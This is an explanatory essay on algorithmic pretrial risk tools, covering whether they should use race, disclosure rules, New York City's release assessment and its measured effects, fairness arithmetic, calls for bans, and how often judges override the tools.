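Ludwig and Mullainathan think that forbidding a risk tool from using race can do harm, even though the rule seems natural. They ask the reader to imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false, while no arrests of white residents are.

Take 100 white and 100 minority defendants, each with one earlier arrest on file. All 100 of the white defendants' earlier arrests followed a real crime, but only 50 of the minority defendants' did. Suppose that 30 percent of the people who committed the earlier crime now miss court, compared with 10 percent of those who did not. (Ludwig and Mullainathan give no figures beyond the share of false arrests.)

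| | White defendants | Minority defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrests | 100 | 100 |
| … that followed a real crime | 100 | 50 |
| People who now miss court | 30 | 20 |
| Risk predicted without race | 25% | 25% |
| Risk predicted with race | 30% | 20% |

If 200 defendants have identical files except for race, and 50 of them miss a court date, a tool that doesn't use race gives each a risk of 25 percent. That is too high for the minority defendants and too low for the white ones. A tool that uses race corrects both predictions because it accounts for arrests being weaker evidence of risk for minority defendants. If the court sets the cutoff for jail at 22 percent, the first tool recommends jail for all the minority defendants and the second recommends it for none of them.

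The better tool corrects for the bias only on average. It still scores the 50 minority defendants whom police wrongly arrested at 20 percent, though their true risk is 10 percent. The correction also works only if police bias doesn't distort the outcome being predicted. A missed court date doesn't depend on whom the police choose to arrest, but if the tool predicted re-arrest and the false arrests continued, it would count them as real failures and learn the bias. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest reducing this danger by using convictions as the outcome, or serious offenses, where police have less discretion.

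Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar effect in real data on college students. They simulated admissions using a national survey and held constant the share of admitted students who would get low grades. Black students made up 7 percent of those admitted when the algorithm ignored race and 19 percent when it used race. School records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, and the algorithm that ignored race ranked some strong Black applicants near the bottom. The data included only 469 Black students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

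Using race this way conflicts with the ban on disparate treatment. The 2019 authors conceded that courts would be very uncomfortable with it, but thought this discomfort might be a mistake. The law has since moved further from their position. When they wrote, the Supreme Court still let colleges consider race to promote diversity, but in 2023 it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

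Some legal scholars object to the broader idea of tuning algorithms for fairness. Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that discrimination law limits how an agency may decide but does not set a balance between groups that the agency should aim for. He considers altering a decision process to produce balanced results "extremely problematic" under current law. But he treats dropping a bad tool and adopting a new one as separate decisions with different legal requirements, so an agency still has considerable room to act when an audit raises concerns. His objection applies most clearly to setting a different cutoff for each group, another option that Ludwig and Mullainathan mention. In the false-arrest example, the algorithm uses race to make its prediction more accurate, though a court might well reject that too.

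### Secrecy, cost and skill

The 2019 paper proposes less openness than it may seem to. At a minimum, it would require builders to store their records for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. Under this rule, a plaintiff's expert could examine the training data while the public saw nothing. This protects the privacy of people whose criminal records are in the data. But it helps only those with a lawsuit and the money for an expert, and few people jailed for some weeks before trial have either. Publishing a tool's formula, purpose and results by group would let journalists and defense lawyers check it without a lawsuit. In 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union and 16 other organisations demanded this kind of public disclosure for policing algorithms.

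Eric Loomis's case shows what can happen without such rules. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge relied on a COMPAS score when sentencing Loomis, who had tried to flee the police in a car used in a shooting. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose workings the company kept secret, and that it unfairly took his sex and race into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, though it told judges not to let the score decide a sentence, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Defendants therefore can't count on a court to make a vendor disclose how its tool works, but a county can make disclosure a condition of buying the tool.

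According to Chicago Booth's *How Making Algorithms Transparent Can Promote Equity*, the 2019 paper predicts that companies will resist both losing secrecy and paying to store so much data. The paper acknowledges that storage could be expensive for something like web search, where new data arrive constantly, but notes that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress made firms keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Storing the data for a pretrial tool is much easier, because its builders train it on one fixed file and seldom change it.

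Legal risk may be a bigger drawback. In an opinion piece for the Manhattan Institute, a consultant reports working with companies that gave up hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms chose better than managers did. The consultant names no companies, but the incentive is real. If records make discrimination easier to prove against an algorithm than against a person, an employer or a county can protect itself by going back to people. Ludwig and his co-authors don't really solve this problem. Doing so would require auditing human decisions as closely as algorithmic ones.

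Someone also has to be able to read the records. Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, argues that algorithms vary so much that many specialised agencies will have to regulate them, each in its own field, and that all these agencies need to build up their data science skills. He adds that the same algorithm can perform differently as new data come in, so approving a tool once would not be enough. A small county is unlikely to hire data scientists, so a state agency would probably have to do the checking for Ludwig's rules to work there.

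### What the law requires in late 2026

Only parts of this programme are law. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It classes as high-risk many tools that police use to assess the risk of offending and many that help judges apply the law. Makers of these tools must document the design, check the training data, keep logs and complete an assessment before sale. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest. No general US federal statute imposes such duties on risk tools in state courts. Under a White House memorandum of April 2025, federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, but the memorandum does not cover those courts. Some states have gone further. In 2019 Idaho opened the records behind pretrial tools to public inspection and barred builders from using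 trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for evidence. New York requires regular validation of its pretrial tools and makes the documentation available on request, and California requires validation at least every three years. None of these three state laws requires a controlled trial before a court starts using a tool.

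## The New York tool, the calls for a ban and the judge's final say

Ludwig has helped build a tool of the kind he recommends. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit, interviews nearly everyone the police hold for a first court hearing and has advised the city's judges on release since the 1970s. Luminosity, a pretrial research company, and the Crime Lab's New York office, led by Ludwig, set out to replace the agency's 2003 scoring system. Courts began using the new tool in November 2019, and the agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) still explains it to judges.

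*Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020) describes how Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York updated the tool using records of about a million arrests between 2009 and 2015. The two teams separately tested some 2,000 possible predictors of missed court dates, then compared results and kept eight. They used logistic regression instead of a newer, more complex method so that people in court could follow the calculation. This probably made the tool somewhat less accurate, since the newer method had done better in the 2018 simulation.

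Every defendant starts with 25 points and loses some for each of these facts. (A bench warrant is a judge's order to arrest someone, usually for missing court.)

| Fact about the defendant | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Last bench warrant under 1 year ago / 1–2 years / 2–5 years | 6 / 4 / 3 |
| Two or more bench warrants in five years | 2 |
| Any conviction in the past year | 2 |
| One / two / three or more misdemeanor convictions in three years | 1 / 2 / 3 |
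| A felony conviction in ten years | 1 |
| Another case pending | 3 |
| Under three years at last two addresses / no address | 2 / 5 |
| No phone contact | 3 |

A person scores 16 if they have a bench warrant from 18 months ago, another pending case and less than three years at their last two addresses. The builders estimated that about 76 in 100 people with scores of 16 to 18 would attend every court date. The tool recommends releasing this person without conditions if the charge is a misdemeanor or a nonviolent felony, but advises the judge to "consider all options" if it is a violent felony.

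The form given to the judge shows how the defendant lost each point, so a defense lawyer can correct a mistake during the hearing. Anyone can calculate a score on the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment* page. The tool is therefore as open as Ludwig wants other tools to be.

### Where the extra release recommendations came from

Ludwig and Mullainathan present the new tool as evidence that algorithms can be "a force for social justice". The old tool recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9 and 83.5 percent. Judges then released 69.4 percent of Black defendants and 72 percent of white defendants, a gap of 2.6 points despite the nearly equal recommendations.

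These figures overstate the algorithm's effect. On an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 50 percent, the old tool scored 67.0 percent and the new one 67.7. That improvement is too small to explain a rise of about 50 points in release recommendations. Most of the rise came from new cutoffs, which the city chose. In a sample of half the cases from 2014, released defendants had missed court in 7,510 cases. The new policy was to recommend release for as many people as possible while keeping the projected number of missed dates from rising above roughly that level. The city could have applied the same policy to the old tool, but the builders compared the old formula at its old cutoffs with the new formula at its new ones.

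The racial comparison has a similar problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan use 2014 cases for the old tool and cases from 2019 and 2020 for the new one. When the builders applied both tools to the same 2014 cases, the gap fell from 9.4 points to 4.3. The rest of the narrowing must have come mostly from changes in which defendants came before the judges.

Gaps measured in percentage points also tend to shrink when a tool recommends release for nearly everyone. Among people who attended all their court dates, the old tool recommended against releasing 42 percent of Black defendants and 26.6 percent of white defendants. For the new tool, the projected figures were 3.6 and 2.7 percent. That is a large gain for these defendants, but the rate for Black defendants is still a third higher than the rate for white defendants.

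Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the tool is well calibrated by race, but it is less well calibrated by sex. Among people scoring 12 to 15, about 72 percent of men and 65 percent of women attended every court date. The builders had not expected perfect calibration from such a simple, transparent tool. Correcting the difference would have meant stricter recommendations for some women.

### Whether the tool met its builders' standard

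Ludwig and Mullainathan want proper evaluation before a tool reaches a court. The New York builders did more than most. They checked the formula on cases they had not used to train it, and consulted seven outside experts, including a board member of the American Civil Liberties Union in Utah. (Another was Ludwig's frequent co-author Jon Kleinberg.)

They had no outcomes for the 16 percent of defendants who stayed in jail until their cases ended. They used the behavior of released defendants with similar records to estimate what these people would have done if released. The projections of missed court dates, and therefore the cutoffs, depended on these estimates. A year later, Ludwig and Mullainathan warned that, because of the selective labels problem, researchers "cannot simply impute the missing outcomes" in this way.

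The builders' tests also did not show how judges would respond. The agency introduced the tool in Manhattan on 12 November 2019 and in the last borough, Staten Island, on 2 December. A slower rollout would have allowed a comparison between boroughs with and without it. On 1 January 2020, New York State abolished bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, and in March the pandemic interrupted the courts. Peterson (2020) reports good early results in *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, but about 60 percent of the cases were unfinished.

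Compared with 2014, judges released more people without conditions, and the gap between white and Black defendants fell from 7.6 points to 2.6. The tool and the new law may both have contributed, but nobody can separate their effects with these figures. Ludwig and Mullainathan invoke the standard of a drug trial, and by that standard New York put the tool into use without the most important test.

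The agency funded the Crime Lab's work on the tool and published both the early results and the later check, Kitzmiller and Gewirtz's *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025). The most useful outside study is Goh, Rempel and Weill's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2025), funded by Arnold Ventures, which developed the Public Safety Assessment. They relied on the agency's data but reported awkward findings. They note that the agency's revalidation put accuracy at 79.6 percent, much higher than the builders had found. Since the formula had not changed, the higher figure must reflect different cases or a different way of measuring outcomes.

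### The arguments for abandoning risk tools

More than 100 civil and human rights organisations signed a statement, quoted in *Arguing the Algorithm* (2020), opposing pretrial risk tools because they "exacerbate racial biases". The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt predicted in 2015 that such tools would "unquestionably aggravate" the racial imbalance in American prisons. Critics argue that police arrest members of some groups more readily, so a tool that learns from arrest records will exaggerate those groups' risk.

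The best-known evidence for this view is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which the company that owns COMPAS disputes. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) found the same pattern in New York data with a test tool that no court used. The tool's overall accuracy was similar across racial groups, but it was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants high risk.

A short calculation shows why a calibrated tool can do this. Let *p* be the share of a group who go on to have the predicted outcome, *v* the share of high scorers who have it, and *m* the share of people with the outcome whom the tool scores low. Out of 100 people, the tool correctly gives 100*p*(1 − *m*) a high score. For each of them, it wrongly gives a high score to (1 − *v*)/*v* others. Dividing the number of wrong high scores by the 100(1 − *p*) people who never have the outcome gives

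false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*)

For a tool with only high and low scores, calibration requires *v* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, they cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal miss rates unless *v* is 1, meaning that every high scorer has the outcome. In the earlier example of an invented court, *v* was 0.60 for both groups. With *p* = 0.40 and *m* = 0.25 for group A, and *p* = 0.28 and *m* = 0.57 for group B, the false positive rates are 33 and 11 percent.

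For a tool like COMPAS, this proof takes each group's re-arrest rate as given, but critics' main complaint is about that rate. If police cause part of the difference between groups, a calibrated tool will reproduce it.

Ludwig and Mullainathan's answer is to predict an outcome that police influence less. New York's tool predicts missed court dates. Goh and colleagues observe that the tools known to disadvantage Black and Hispanic people all predict re-arrest. Between 2021 and 2023, the New York tool recommended release for 87 percent of Black, 88 percent of Hispanic and 85 percent of white defendants. Harcourt's "unquestionably" does not fit these similar rates. Still, the tool deducts points for convictions and pending cases, which depend partly on whom the police arrest.

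Critics can also draw on Koepke and Robinson's warning about "zombie predictions", that a tool trained on the old system may overstate the risk of release after a state reforms bail or courts get better at reminding people of their court dates. New York is a good test because its tool was trained on arrests between 2009 and 2013 and went into use weeks before the bail law changed. The builders expected 93 percent of people with the top score to attend every court date, and in 2022 and 2023, 96 percent did. Fewer than half of the people scoring 11 or lower attended every date, although the builders had projected 63 percent for those scoring 9 to 11, the largest part of that group.

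So the ranking of defendants held up, but the attendance rates given to judges became outdated, too high in some cases and too low in others. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency updated them in March 2026, according to its *Updating the Data* (2026). The objection is a reason to update tools much more often than that, and it would justify dropping a tool that nobody maintains.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and Ben Green in his 2026 book, object more broadly that measures of accuracy and fairness miss what institutions do with a tool. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a tool for predicting re-offending, applies this objection in a practical case against such tools, arguing that they take a lot of resources and "have not demonstrated positive on-the-ground impacts". Ludwig and Mullainathan agree with much of this. "Algorithms don't make decisions,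 people do," they write. To answer the objection fully, they would need trials in which giving judges a tool improved outcomes for defendants, but the randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment found no such improvement.

### Compared with what?

Ludwig usually replies to calls for a ban that unaided judges are worse, and he has good evidence for this on racial disparity. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the near-random assignment of New York judges to separate the effect of their decisions from differences in defendants' risk. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the judges' decisions. A ban would not reduce that part of the gap if the same judges kept deciding the same cases.

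The reply is much weaker against someone who wants judges to jail fewer people or wants to abolish money bail. New York did some of this in 2020 by changing the law, which didn't require an algorithm. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Testing the Long-Term Impact of Bail Reform Across New York State* compared similar defendants before and after the reform, and found that removing the option of bail for most lesser charges substantially reduced re-offending in New York City. A city that can move a cutoff to recommend release for 85 percent of defendants could also ask the state legislature to make release the rule.

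Ludwig and Mullainathan compare algorithms with judges' present decisions, not with this option. The option has limits, though. The design firm ideas42 (2021), which worked on the New York tool, points out that conditions that replace bail, such as electronic monitoring, can also do harm if courts overuse them. And New York kept bail for nearly all violent felonies. Judges still have to decide those cases, so it matters whether they decide better with a tool or without one.

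### The override problem

A tool's recommendation is useful only if the judge knows when to follow it. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the override problem. An algorithm is trained on far more cases than any judge will see, but the judge can see facts about a defendant that are not in the file. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe two situations in which the judge and the algorithm disagree.

In the first, the judge's extra information helps. Suppose the tool takes off five points because a defendant has no address, and the judge learns in court that the defendant has just moved in with a sister, who is sitting in the front row. If the algorithm had this information it would change its prediction, so the judge is right to override it. In the second, the extra information misleads. The defendant slouches and answers rudely, and the judge takes this as a sign of someone who will not come back.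 An algorithm that had learned how little manner predicts would stick to its original answer. (The sister and the slouch are invented examples.)

Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore reject the idea that judges should follow a tool as often as possible. Judges need to learn which situation they are in, which is hard because they often can't see their mistakes. A judge who jails someone against the tool's advice will never know whether that person would have come to court. Research in medicine gives some reason for hope, although doctors can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, which makes their mistakes easier to see. Radiologists got better at detecting breast cancer when researchers showed them an algorithm's results in a familiar format, and a doctor and an algorithm together have diagnosed skin cancer better than either alone.

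The economists Victoria Angelova and Will Dobbie and the legal scholar Crystal Yang studied judges who overrode a pretrial tool. They found that about 90 percent of these judges did worse than the tool would have done, and the other 10 percent did better. This is evidence against trusting judicial discretion in general, but a rule forbidding overrides would also stop the best judges from improving on the tool's decisions.

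### What people do with the advice

Goh and colleagues studied 251,917 New York cases from 2021 to 2023. A comparison with Peterson's early results shows that judges agreed with the tool less over time. The table shows how often judges released defendants without conditions when the tool recommended it.

| Most serious charge | November 2019 to March 2020 | 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanor | 88.7% | 83% |
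| Nonviolent felony | 66.7% | 51% |
| Violent felony | 43.9% | 30% |

When judges disagree with the tool, they usually deny release that it recommended. In violent felony cases, judges agreed 96 percent of the time when the tool recommended against unconditional release. When the tool recommended release, they granted it to 43 percent of white, 32 percent of Hispanic and 26 percent of Black defendants. Adjusting for charges, criminal record and other differences reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 percentage points to 9. Goh and colleagues think judges count a criminal record and unstable housing twice, since the tool's score already includes them.

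That may be right, but the study can't show that the overrides were mistakes. The agency's revalidation found that 92 percent of people with violent felony charges and a release recommendation attended every court date, but this covers only people who were free before trial. Judges may also have been worried about something other than court attendance, since they followed the recommendation in 48 percent of violent felony assault cases but only 11 percent of those involving guns. New York law does not let them jail someone as a danger to the public, and the tool does not predict danger. If judges consider danger anyway, this is a real-world example of omitted payoff bias. Goh and colleagues also could not tell whether the judges had looked at the form at all.

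Megan Stevenson, a law professor whose work Ludwig and Mullainathan cite, found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges gradually went back to deciding as they had before within a few years of the state requiring them to consider a risk score. Advice can still change what judges do. Between 2011 and 2013, the recommendations that Kentucky judges received changed while the underlying predictions stayed the same, and this alone affected their bail decisions. But judges have reason to resist lenient advice. Stevenson and Doleac note in *Roadblock to Reform* that twenty-nine states elect their trial judges, and a judge who looks "soft on crime" risks losing the job.

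This evidence should trouble supporters of algorithms at least as much as it does critics. In New York, the share of Black defendants recommended for release rose by 52 percentage points between the old tool's figures and the new one's. The share whom judges released without conditions rose by less than 7 points, even though a new law also favored release. The "free lunch" calculation for New York assumed that judges would achieve a quarter of the simulated cut in jailing, but nobody has yet measured whether they did.

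Even people with good reason to want better predictions may not use them. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers, Stevenson among them, could not measure its effect on sentencing. In interviews, some lawyers said they distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. Others doubted that it was worth changing how they worked, or had ethical concerns about its design.
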